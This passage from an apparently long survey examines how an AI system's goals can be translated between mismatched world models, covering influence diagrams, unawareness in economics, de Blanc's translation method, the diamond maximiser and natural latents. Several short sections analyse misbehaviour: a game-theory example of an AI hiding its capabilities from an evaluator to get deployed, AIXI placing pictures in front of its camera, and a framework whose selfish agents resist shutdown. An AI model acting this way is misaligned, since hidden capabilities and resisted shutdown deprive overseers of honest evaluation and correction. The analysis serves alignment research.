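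For the patient, the graph looks like this:

```
              drug                  (the system's decision)
             /    \
            v      v
        virus ---> symptoms         (chance variables)
            \      /
           ? \    / ?
              v  v
        patient's utility
```

Somebody has to decide which of the two arrows with question marks to keep. The painkiller is a mistake if only "virus" has an arrow to the utility, and the right choice if only "symptoms" does. The modeller could add a node called "ill" between these variables and the utility, but specifying whether she is ill for each combination of virus and symptoms is the same translation task. The diagram does make the assumption easy to find. The impossibility theorem that Friedl and colleagues proved with such diagrams also assumes shared variables, because each question to the AI system names a variable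 in the graph.

### When a variable is missing or merged

The system's model can also be less detailed than the patient's. Suppose it contains symptoms but no virus, while the patient knows about viruses and wants to be rid of hers. The system can give her the painkiller, the antiviral or no treatment, which would leave her with both the virus and the symptoms. The probability that she ends up without symptoms is 0.9 with the painkiller, 0.7 with the antiviral and 0 with no treatment. The system can assign utilities only to "symptoms" and "no symptoms", so the expected utility of each option is linear in this probability, and the antiviral's always lies between the other two. If "no symptoms" has the higher utility, the system gives the painkiller, and if "symptoms" does, it gives nothing. No utility function over its outcomes ranks the antiviral above both alternatives, so the designers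 have to change its model.

Merging the variables for the virus and the symptoms is harder to detect. Suppose the system has a single variable, "sick", because it has only seen the virus and the symptoms together. It learned this variable from patients' complaints, so it predicts that the painkiller cures sickness with probability 0.9. The obvious translation of "ill" is now "sick", which is correct for every past patient. Someone comparing the two utility functions would find that they agree perfectly. But if the patient cares about the virus, she gets a utility of 0 when the system expected 0.9. A system with both variables could at least recognize a silent infection as a new case and ask her about it, but this one cannot represent the question.

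The patient's variable may also have no counterpart in the system's model, like the humours that Wentworth's physician wanted to balance. In that case, regret is undefined rather than merely ambiguous.

### Influence diagrams with incomplete information

Some formalisms do let the parties have different models. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) to agents who disagree about what game they are playing. It replaces the single diagram with a set of possible diagrams, one of which is correct. Each diagram comes with a specification of every agent's beliefs about which one is correct.

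In the running example, a human evaluates an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low capabilities otherwise. The system decides which level to display, and the human then decides whether to deploy it. The system gets 1 if she deploys it and −1 if she doesn't. She is testing for honesty and can see the system's true capabilities. She gets 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. The system mistakenly believes that she is testing for dangerous capabilities, that she can't see its true level, and that she gets 1 for deploying a weak system and −5 for a strong one.

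In the game the system believes it is playing, it should always display low capabilities. The human would then deploy it, since her expected utility would be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and the system would get 1 every time. In the real game, she catches it whenever it has high capabilities, so it averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whereas it would have gotten 1 by being honest.

Game theorists usually handle differences in belief by deriving them from a prior that everyone shares, a method due to John Harsanyi. It fails here because the system is certain of a false game. A shared prior would have to give the real game a probability of zero, and then the human couldn't believe in it either. Foxabbott and colleagues drop the shared prior. They prove that equilibria still exist when everything is finite and the agents forget nothing, but find that some of these equilibria make little sense. For example,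 the human may act at random in the imaginary game because she doesn't believe in it, even though the system expects her to act rationally there. So they also give a method that starts with the simplest beliefs in the hierarchy and works upwards, finding the best response at each level.

This framework could contain both the patient's model and the system's, because its diagrams don't need to have the same variables. Observations and actions connect the diagrams. An agent treats situations in two diagrams as the same if it would observe the same things and have the same options in both. The patient and the system would need to agree only on what she complained of and which bottles are on the shelf.

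That is much less than a shared set of outcomes, and Foxabbott and colleagues suggest that their framework could help describe people and AI systems with different conceptual models. The framework doesn't yet include a definition of when such a system is aligned. Each agent calculates expected utility using the diagrams it believes in, so the patient's calculation is about "well" and "ill" and the system's is about viruses and symptoms. How well the patient actually does is given by her utility node in the correct diagram, and the modeller has to connect that node to the variables there. The evaluation example doesn't test this, because its two diagrams contain the same variables and differ only in what the human can see and what she wants.

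### Goal alignment with a mistaken view of the robot

*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) looks at a more ordinary mismatch, in which a person misunderstands what a robot can do. Someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. She wants it made with the good tea leaves but forgets to say so, and the easiest plan uses poor ones from the bottom of the cupboard. She also suggests that the robot fetch the ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea, but she doesn't know that it can't climb ladders.

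Her plan still gives the robot information about her goal. The robot simulates the plan in her model of the world to find the state she would expect at the end, in which there is tea, the leaves are good and someone has used the ladder. Her true goal must be some subset of these facts. If the robot can bring about all of them in its own way, it doesn't need to ask anything. Otherwise it asks about individual facts, starting with those whose answers are likely to be most useful, until it finds a plan that is certain to satisfy her or learns that there isn't one. In the tea example, it asked an average of 4.2 out of 8 possible questions.

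Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested the method on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, the robot needed no questions. In one problem with 55 facts to consider, it asked about 29 of them on average, but in problems where blocks have to be stacked, the method saved hardly any questions. No people took part in the tests. Instead, they produced the "human" models by randomly deleting some preconditions and effects of actions from the correct models, and gave the robot full access to the altered versions.

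The method would work well for the patient if she and the system shared the facts "virus" and "symptoms". She expects a cure to remove both, so the system would look for a treatment that does and choose the antiviral, the cautious option. However, the method assumes that both parties have the same list of facts. Mechergui and Sreedharan write that existing methods can easily relax this assumption, which seems optimistic. If the patient's list contains only "well", the simulation ends in a state called "well", and the system can't tell which treatments would produce it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) allows a person and an AI system to have different features, but it assumes an exact linear translation between them.

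Asking about individual facts is still a good idea, because people can often answer questions about things they would never think to mention, such as whether they would mind if the robot made the tea without water. But they can't answer questions they don't understand. A patient who had never heard of viruses couldn't say whether she minded carrying one. She could learn about them first, and economists have studied how such learning affects a person's preferences.

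### Unawareness in economics

Economists distinguish being uncertain about something from being unaware of it, which means never having thought of it. In 1998, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed that a standard model with a single set of states can't represent unawareness, because anyone in it who is unaware of anything is unaware of everything and knows nothing. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) starts from this result.

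Suppose the patient is unaware of viruses. She is then also unaware that she is unaware of them. Someone who is unaware of a fact doesn't know that she doesn't know it, so the patient doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of viruses. But nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular thing, so "she doesn't know that she is unaware of viruses" is true in every state, and the patient doesn't know it. Anything she knew would imply that statement, so she knows nothing.

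Heifetz and colleagues avoid this by using many sets of states, some with richer vocabularies than others. With three facts p, q and r, there are eight sets, one for each selection of facts. A state that describes only q belongs neither to the event "r is true" nor to the event "r is false", because it doesn't mention r. A person is unaware of r when none of the states she considers possible mention r.

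Different people can be unaware of different things. In one example, the owner of a firm knows that there may be a lawsuit but has never thought of a possible innovation, while a potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. The firm is worth 100 if neither happens. The buyer thinks it is worth at least 100 and the owner thinks it is worth at most 100, so both are happy to trade at that price. If both had been aware of everything and started from the same prior, standard theorems would have ruled out a trade like this.

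Of the formalisms discussed here, this one comes closest to describing an ontology mismatch. It represents missing variables directly and can also handle merged ones. But it requires a projection to be given from each richer set of states to each poorer one, mapping every state in the richer set to exactly one state in the poorer set. Kosoy's interpretation map has the same form. In the patient example, the projection would map each combination of virus and symptoms to "well" or "ill", and any of the four translations that fit the data would satisfy the definition.

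Heifetz and colleagues also assume that any two sets of states have a richer set that can express everything in both. For humours and modern medicine, a modeller could always construct one by pairing every state of the humours with every state of the body as a modern doctor describes it. But the pairing alone doesn't determine which imbalance, if any, corresponds to which infection.

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, consider one person whose awareness grows. She may discover new actions, new consequences, or new links between them. When she learns of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones stay the same. Suppose she thought a cough was caused by a cold with probability 0.75 and by flu with probability 0.25. If she then gives a newly discovered illness a probability of 0.2, the probability of a cold falls to 0.6 and that of flu to 0.2. Karni and Vierø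 also assume that she ranks lotteries the same way whatever acts she is considering. If she preferred a 70% chance of being well to a 60% chance before the discovery, she still does afterward.

The person decides for herself how she values a new consequence once she understands it, so no translation map has to come from outside. This suggests that a system should explain silent infections to the patient and then ask how she values them. The rule about old lotteries is less useful to her because it assumes that the old consequences are still intact, and "well" is not intact if it turns out to have covered both healthy people and people with silent infections. She might decide that she had only ever meant healthy people, or that a silent infection is fine. Either answer is consistent with all her earlier preferences.

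In a later model by Karni and Vierø (2016), a person can assign utility to consequences that she can't yet describe and that may not exist. A patient could use this utility to express a general wariness of unfamiliar drugs. But it would guide an AI system only crudely, because it wouldn't distinguish a silent infection from any other unforeseen outcome.

If the system explains the options, it can also choose what to leave out. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, study a principal who is unaware of some of the available actions. The agent first decides which of these to reveal. The principal then decides which of the actions she is aware of to permit. Finally, the agent learns the circumstances, θ, and picks a permitted action, y. In every circumstance, the agent wants a somewhat higher action than the principal does.

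Auster and Pavoni find conditions under which the agent gains by concealing moderate actions. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The principal wants the action y to equal θ, the agent wants y to be 0.1 higher, and each loses the square of the distance from their ideal. If the principal knew about every action, she would forbid anything above 0.9. But if the agent conceals everything between 0.8 and 0.99, she does better to permit 0.99 than to stop at 0.8, so the agent can choose a higher action than she would otherwise have allowed. Auster and Pavoni also surveyed about 1,400 retail investors in Italy. Those who knew less about finance reported that advisers had offered them fewer products, which they perceived as more extreme. These self-reports fit the prediction, but they can't establish that the advisers concealed anything deliberately.

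Payoffs for both parties in this model depend on the same θ and y, and the principal fully understands any action as soon as the agent reveals it, so she has no translation problem. Until then, she has no access to the part of her payoff function that covers that action. She can partly protect herself by agreeing to consider new proposals after the agent has learned the circumstances, which can benefit both of them. However, this agreement gives the agent less reason to reveal actions at the start. She also learns less from a proposal than a fully aware principal would, because she can't compare it with the ones the agent would have made in other circumstances.

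## Translating a utility function from one world model to another

Heifetz and colleagues' projections and Kosoy's interpretation map both connect a detailed model to a simpler one, but someone has to find the right map. This search is easiest to study in a single agent that improves its own world model, because that agent has both the old model and the new one. De Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for the case where an agent has adopted a better model and its goal is undefined in the new model.

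### The diamond maximiser

The standard example is a machine that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. It comes from *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website Eliezer Yudkowsky started to explain AI safety research. The goal looks easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. The machine has unlimited computing power, so no failure can be due to a lack of it.

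Ontology identification means linking a goal to the right things in a world model whose form nobody knows in advance. This is difficult when the goal concerns diamonds because we may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, and even if we did, we might not be able to find diamonds in the machine's model.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an ideal agent, illustrates the second difficulty. It considers every computer program that could be producing its inputs and relies on those that predict best. One of these programs may contain a detailed simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for reading the number of diamonds out of an arbitrary program. If the designers reward pictures of diamonds instead, AIXI will put pictures in front of its camera.

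Suppose the designers allow only programs that simulate a universe of classical atoms, as physicists understood them around 1900. Each simulated atom has a type, which is 6 for carbon, and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The agent can then count diamonds by counting the type-6 atoms with exactly four other type-6 atoms on their lists.

This works until the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses contains a proton, so it can't conclude, as we would expect, that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons plus some electrons, and carry on making diamonds. The simplest classical universe that fits the data has a giant computer, itself made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation. What it would do is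 hard to predict, but we have no reason to expect many diamonds in our universe.

Arbital considers several remedies:

- **Readable hypotheses.** The designers could restrict the agent to a language they understand, such as causal graphs, and hope that the best hypothesis has a category for diamond. However, the best graph might just simulate some other program that does the predicting.
- **Searching by description.** They could look in the model for things made of six X's, six Y's and six Z's that bond to four of their own kind in a tetrahedron, and repeat the search whenever the model changes. This requires a good guess about how the model will represent protons, neutrons and electrons.
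- **Labelled pictures.** They could define diamond as whatever causes certain pictures. Arbital credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with a strange objection: a very advanced agent might decide that distant superintelligences are probably simulating it, which would make them the likeliest cause of the pictures.
- **Asking the programmers.** An agent that thinks of programmers as things made of classical atoms may no longer know whom to ask.

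A commenter on the page argued that the problem is an artefact of the example, because whatever process taught the agent what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics. This is a good argument against writing goals by hand, which Arbital also advises against. But the agent would still need a way to check that the relearned concept is the one its designers meant. It might need to do this long before it discovers any new physics, since finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds would also break the link between its goal and its world model.

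### De Blanc's method

In 2011, de Blanc proposed a formula for carrying a utility function over to a new model, for models with finitely many states. Arbital's page, which was online by 2016, states that nobody had even a candidate formula, which therefore seems too strong.

In such a model, the world is in one of n hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action x, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. A matrix Tˣ contains the transition probabilities for action x, and a matrix A contains the observation probabilities. Each column of either matrix gives the probabilities conditional on one state. The old model O₀ and the new model O₁ have the same actions and observations, but their states may differ.

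The translation map φ gives every new state s a probability distribution over the old states. The old utility function U then provides a utility for s:

(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(s₀ | s) · U(s₀), summed over all old states s₀.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever the names of their states, and to be as close as possible to a perfect one-to-one match. Testing this requires a second map from old states to new ones, which de Blanc writes as φ⁻¹ even though it is usually not a true inverse. The idea is that each model should be able to simulate the other. Start with a new state, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction:

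φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and φ T₁ˣ φ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ.

The models should also predict similar observations, so A₀φ should be close to A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. De Blanc measures each error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between matching columns and picks the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

In the example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs produced this φ:

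| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one, and the middle cell is about equally likely to be the old second or third cell. The utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1 in the old model and are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 in the new one. The agent still walks to the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc concedes that one could also argue, somewhat less naturally, for the fourth cell, because the corridor turned out to be longer than expected.

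Other goals translate less well. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third cell, its new utilities would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, so it would go to the fourth cell. This treats the goal as "one step from the right end" rather than "two steps from the left end", but both descriptions fit the old third cell, and whoever set the goal could have meant either. The agent would also prefer a coin flip between the fourth and fifth cells, with an expected utility of 0.5, to being in the middle cell for certain, with a utility of 0.496, although nothing in the original goal supports that preference.

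De Blanc's criterion rules out deterministic maps, which would avoid such in-between values. A step to the right in the old corridor can end in only three cells. If φ⁻¹ sent each old cell to a single new one, the translated prediction would cover at most three new cells, but a step to the right in the new corridor can end in four. The missing cell would have a predicted probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. So φ⁻¹ has to spread some old cells over several new ones. It sends the old second cell to the new second cell with probability 0.715 and to the middle cell with probability 0.270.

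This spreading loses information. Translating from the old model to the new one and back returns every old cell to itself at least 85% of the time. Translating from the new model to the old one and back returns the new model's middle cell to itself only 28% of the time and sends it to each of its neighbours about 36% of the time. De Blanc describes both round trips as close to perfect, which overstates the accuracy of the second.

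De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. With 20 yes-or-no variables, a model has about a million states, so a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. The method also requires the agent's sensors and actions to stay the same. That is reasonable for one agent that changes its world model, but a person and an AI system may have very different senses and abilities.

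### What structure alone cannot settle

De Blanc's method ignores the names of states, which causes trouble for goals about things that nobody observes. A very simple model of Wentworth's friend, who went missing ten years ago, might have two states, alive and dead, that never change and produce the same observations. If the new model has the same two states, matching "alive" with "alive" gives a total error of zero, but so does matching "alive" with "dead". An agent that used the second map would start wanting the friend to be dead. In a richer model, living people leave traces that would distinguish the two states, but the method can only use differences that affect predictions.

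If the new model splits an old state, the method does choose an answer, but the principal may have no reason to accept it. Suppose the patient who only knew "well" and "ill" has a symptomless infection that causes no complaints and doesn't change until someone treats it. The infection looks and behaves like "well" in her old model, so translating it as "well" gives the smallest error. The system then gives her the painkiller, however much she would mind carrying the virus.

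The diamond maximiser has the same problem with carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Arbital compares this to the question of whether chimpanzees are persons. We could know everything about chimpanzees' frontal cortex, capacity for empathy and lack of recursive language, and still disagree about how much to care about them.

When the new model merges old states, φ can only average their utilities. If the walker's "free and dry" and "dry but encumbered" become a single state, an even split gives it a utility of 7.5, which is no better for the walker than any other single number. Missing referents are a worse problem because φ assigns every new state a distribution over old ones. It would match states of the body to states of the humours even though there are no humours, and only a large total error would indicate that something was wrong.

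Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the ontology identification problem is really several problems that need different solutions. The easiest cases have bridge laws, which connect the terms of two theories, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. Pain is harder because it may have one physical basis in humans and another in chimpanzees, so a single law can't cover both. The hardest cases are pairs of theories such as Newton's and Einstein's, in which a word like "mass" changes its role so much that one meaning can't be logically derived from the other.

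Some of Pärnpuu's cases involve no change in the level of detail. In a variation on the corridor, the agent can move only along the second row of a grid, and then the first row grows by one cell. It is now unclear whether the "right end" is still the end of the agent's row or a cell that the agent can't reach. In another case, medieval designers who blame disease on witches build a machine to fight disease by killing witches. A better model would show that the killings don't help, but no bridge law connects witches to bacteria. The sensible repair is to return to the aim of reducing disease.

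Pärnpuu makes a good case that one formula is unlikely to suit all these examples, but does not rule out that a unified solution might eventually be found. The thesis's own remedies are less developed. One is to simulate whether a wider model makes the goal more or less achievable, which requires a measure of success that still applies after the model changes.

Philosophers have also studied when the terms of an old theory still refer to anything. David Lewis, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), starts with a theory that introduces new terms t₁, …, tₙ and replaces them with variables to get a formula, T[x₁, …, xₙ]. If exactly one set of things satisfies this formula, the terms name those things. If nothing fits exactly but one candidate comes near enough, the terms can name that candidate. If nothing comes close, they name nothing, as with "phlogiston", a substance that chemists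 once used to explain burning. Lewis also argues that we don't have to assume bridge laws separately. If a new theory implies that certain things are the only ones that satisfy the formula, it follows that the old terms name them.

Lewis's rule could help the patient. Suppose she believes that an illness makes people cough, spreads from person to person, and can be cured with medicine. The virus fits this description, but the symptoms don't, because a cough doesn't cause itself. So "ill" means having the virus, and the system should choose the antiviral. Lewis's rule improves on de Blanc's here because it uses what the patient thinks illness is, as well as how her model's states behave.

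But if she also believes that ill people always feel unwell, a silent infection only partly fits her theory. The answer then depends on which of her beliefs define "ill" and which are merely beliefs about illness. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, calls this the main puzzle about such definitions, because nothing seems to settle it. Lewis also doesn't say how near is "near enough".

Another problem is that several sets of things may satisfy the formula. Lewis says that the terms then name nothing, but he expects good theories to avoid this because they also contain many words that people already understand. He adds that anyone who tried to interpret a theory using only words for observations might well end up with several rival interpretations. An AI system that shares only sense data with a person is in that position, as the example of the missing friend showed.

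### Ontological crises in people

In *Ontological crisis in humans*, Wei Dai suspects that people haven't translated their values into new world models, even though they have kept caring about one another through several revolutions in physics. Their continued caring therefore may not show that translation is easier than these examples imply. Dai imagines a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model made up of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot's utility function is defined in terms of coins, so it crashes when its input no longer includes any.

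Human world models also contain basic objects that physics doesn't. Dai lists the self, other people and "dumb matter". In our everyday model, pain is a property of a person, and being selfish just means treating the object labelled "self" differently from the others. An AI system whose model contained only particles would need a detailed description of itself before it could be selfish.

One reader replied that learning that apples are made of atoms had never made it hard to eat them. Dai has a good explanation. People keep their everyday model and consult physics only where it improves a prediction, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. Dai doubts this will still work if people can copy themselves, run on unfamiliar hardware or merge into group minds.

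Dai also does not accept religious doubt as evidence that people can manage a real ontological crisis. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives losing faith in God as a clear human example, but Dai considers it a mild one at most, because a world of people and matter is much like the believer's world with the number of gods set to zero. Those two worlds are far more like each other than either is like a world of particles. Dai suggests that no translation to physics may be principled enough to satisfy us, because evolution put our everyday model together haphazardly. Another reader thought it more likely that there would be too many acceptable translations and no way to choose between them.

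Lewis's *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* offers one way to begin. It treats common-sense psychology as a theory like any other. On this view, pain is whatever state does the things that common sense says pain does, such as following injuries and making people cry out. An agent that models the world as particles could at least use this definition to look for pain, though it may find one state in humans and a different one in chimpanzees.

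In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky defends the more general principle that if X turns out to consist of Y, then by default Y takes X's place in the utility function. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake, and scientists then found that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky recommends concluding that heat was this motion all along, and valuing the motion as one had valued the warmth, rather than despairing that the universe contains no real heat.

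The default needs adjusting when a concept splits. Someone who had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing might go on valuing both, or might decide that they had little in common. When a concept has no referent, Yudkowsky distinguishes between feelings and theories. People who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that they valued this fluid, should go back to their original feelings about warmth and connect those to the motion of particles, rather than look for the most similar fluid. Someone whose morality rested on God's commands could do the same after losing faith. Pärnpuu's witch-hunters should also do roughly this.

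It is less clear how far back to go. Yudkowsky points out that many moral convictions worth keeping, including opposition to slavery, grew partly out of religious beliefs that may be false. Removing everything that ever depended on a mistake could remove these convictions, while keeping every theory would preserve cruel and incoherent ones. He suggests that the choice may depend on what each procedure produces, perhaps with one person allowed to look at the results and reject a horrifying one. A possible objection is that ancient Greeks might have rejected our values as horrifying because we care so little about a glorious death in battle.

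The principle is persuasive as advice to people already inclined to save what they value. Yudkowsky admits that it can't refute an agent that has consistently stopped caring about heat. It also isn't an algorithm for an AI system, because it assumes the discovery that X consists of Y has already been made, and finding that correspondence is most of the difficulty in the diamond example.

### Fixing the form of the goal in advance

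A designer could instead write the goal in a form meant to fit any model the agent might learn. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes writing it as a specification that the agent matches to structures in its model after learning it. The specification could include text, pictures, sounds or tables of numbers. For example, it might set the utility to 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, and include enough information to identify him.

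One of Hibbard's two toy examples has an environment with three yes-or-no variables, two of which the agent can see. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches "the variable that is not observed". After a long training period, the agent is very likely to learn the correct model, which has exactly one hidden variable, so the specification refers to that variable. The agent also has a delusion box, but would lose track of the hidden variable if it used the box. In the other example, an agent that keeps observing its environment earns an average utility of 0.875, while one that blinds itself earns 0.5.

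These examples show that a goal can refer to something the agent doesn't observe without naming it in advance. However, the specification works only because there is exactly one hidden variable. If the agent learned a model with two or none, the specification wouldn't identify a single variable. Hibbard acknowledges this and says the agent might then fail or keep searching. He expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications that match. But he assumes an algorithm that does the matching, which for a goal like John Smith's health means assuming a solution to much of the ontology identification problem.

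*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* rejects what it calls "reductive utility", the view that a utility function assigns a number to each complete physical configuration of the universe. If a person's preferences are about events such as "my friend is happy", a new theory of physics doesn't leave those preferences undefined. Defining preferences over events seems closer to how people think, but an AI system serving that person would still face the pointers problem.

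In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define an agent's utility by which programs the universe is running and what they output. Each of the agent's hypotheses has its own set of physical states and includes beliefs about how those states relate to the programs' outputs. The same program can run in a universe of atoms or of quantum fields, so the goal remains defined when the physics changes. For a diamond maximiser, the relevant programs would be simulations of the physics used to define "diamond".

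Kosoy and Appel use an operation called the bridge transform to determine which programs are running. Roughly, the universe is running a program if the physical state depends on the program's output. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether a program outputs 0 or 1, and believes that a lamp is lit with probability 0.2 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The two distributions overlap by 0.3, which is 0.2 for "lit" plus 0.1 for "unlit". The probability that the universe is not running the program is then at most 0.3. If the lamp were equally likely to be lit in both cases, it would give no evidence that the program was running.

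Kosoy and Appel considered equipping each hypothesis with a map from physical states to the things the agent values, like the interpretation map in Kosoy's restatement of the pointers problem. They decided against it because it makes some absurd hypotheses too simple. Once a hypothesis contains a rule for finding paperclips, it takes little extra complexity to add that a constant of physics will double if all the paperclips are red.

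Their alternative moves the pointers problem to the choice of program. Someone has to decide which computation corresponds to a friend's happiness, and most people don't know which one it is. The approach also seems to imply that a computer running a sufficiently detailed simulation of diamonds is as good as diamonds. That may be acceptable for minds, but not for someone who wants physical diamonds.

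A more technical problem is what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but not that one isn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal it. Their agents can therefore never count it as a loss when more computations run. A selfish agent has to treat its own death as the worst possible outcome and welcome every additional copy of itself, which makes it harder to get it to shut down. An agent that cares about others can't regard a world full of suffering as worse than an empty one. Many people would, so an AI system of this kind could not represent their values.

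Kosoy and Appel suggest four possible responses. The one they find most plausible is that humans are not perfect physicalists, so a theory of human values may need to give the observer a special place after all. The second is that the formalism is wrong, but the simplest way to remove the principle spoils how the theory handles more detailed models. The third is that people who don't rank death last are implicitly allowing for some kind of afterlife. The fourth is to accept the principle and its odd consequences. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew of required biting "a strange philosophical bullet".

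## When two world models must share a concept

Every translation method so far looks for the best match between two given models. None guarantees that a good match exists, and agents can make the same predictions with different latent variables, as in the example of the two weather models.

The philosopher W. V. Quine made this worry famous. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. In 1975 he made the similar claim that two scientific theories might fit all possible observations equally well and still contradict each other.

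In practice, translation usually works. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell infer that a baby must narrow down the possible referents almost completely before hearing the word. They also cite signs that trained neural networks converge on similar internal representations. Such observations motivate the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds in the same environment will form many of the same concepts because of how the environment is structured. If this is true of the things people value, ontology mismatch is a much smaller problem. But agreement among people is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since people also have similar brains.

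*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, uses a gas to argue that different observers would share a concept. The molecules in a closed box keep colliding, and each collision multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. Even a superintelligence would begin with some uncertainty, so its knowledge of individual molecules would soon be useless. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box would still help it predict what the gas does next. The same is true for a human or an alien, so each would do best to summarise the gas by its temperature, number of molecules and volume. This argument depends on how gases behave and hardly at all on how the observer thinks. It is convincing for gases, but it does not by itself cover most of what people care about.

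### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems apply the idea more widely. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models agree on the probability of every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂. In the gas example, X₁ and X₂ could be the exact states of two small chunks of gas, some distance apart.

Alice and Bob may use completely different latent variables, with one restriction. Each agent's latent variable Λ has to explain everything that connects the two observables. Once we know Λ, learning X₁ doesn't help to predict X₂:

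P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

This condition is called mediation. Temperature satisfies it, because one chunk of gas carries information about a distant chunk only by revealing the temperature.

The other condition is redundancy. A variable is redundant if each observable determines it without help from the other:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

Temperature nearly satisfies redundancy, since measuring either chunk gives almost the same answer. Another example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which is visible in any small patch of the bicycle's frame. A latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

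The main theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant, so we can calculate R from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given M, the two observables are independent, so the two calculated values must be independent too. But they are always equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of M therefore allows only one value of R, so R is a function of M.

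If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so hers is a function f of his. Alice can rely on this without knowing anything else about how Bob's model works. If her utility function U depends only on her natural latent, Bob can evaluate it as U(f(Λ_B)), where Λ_B is his latent. Unlike de Blanc's map, f doesn't have to spread any of Bob's states over several of Alice's. If Bob's latent is natural too, each latent determines the other, and they differ only in how Alice and Bob label the values.

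No other kind of latent variable gives Alice this guarantee. Bob's latent might be X₁ itself, which satisfies mediation because someone who already knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses, it has to be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Being a function of each variable separately is the redundancy condition. To guarantee translation for any other concept, we would have to assume more about Bob.

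The guarantee is limited because a function can be hard to find or compute. If Bob's latent consists of the position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk, he "has" the temperature only in the sense that somebody could calculate it. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) criticises information theory in general on this point, because it describes what information a representation preserves but not how the representation is organised. Wentworth lists the same gap among the open problems in *The Plan*. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many systems to represent natural latents more directly. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that must make its predictions through a channel of limited capacity benefits from keeping it and dropping everything else. This argument about what training favours is plausible, but they haven't proved it.

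### How much error the theorem tolerates

Exact natural latents are rare because they exist only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂ and the observables are otherwise independent. At the weather station, any thermometer reading can occur with any rainfall reading, so the only functions that always agree are constants, and sunshine is therefore not an exact natural latent.

Fortunately, the theorem has an approximate version. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty about R that either observable leaves, and let ε_med be the error in the mediation condition, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Then

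H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol doesn't know a coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables. The bias mediates between them exactly, so ε_med is zero.

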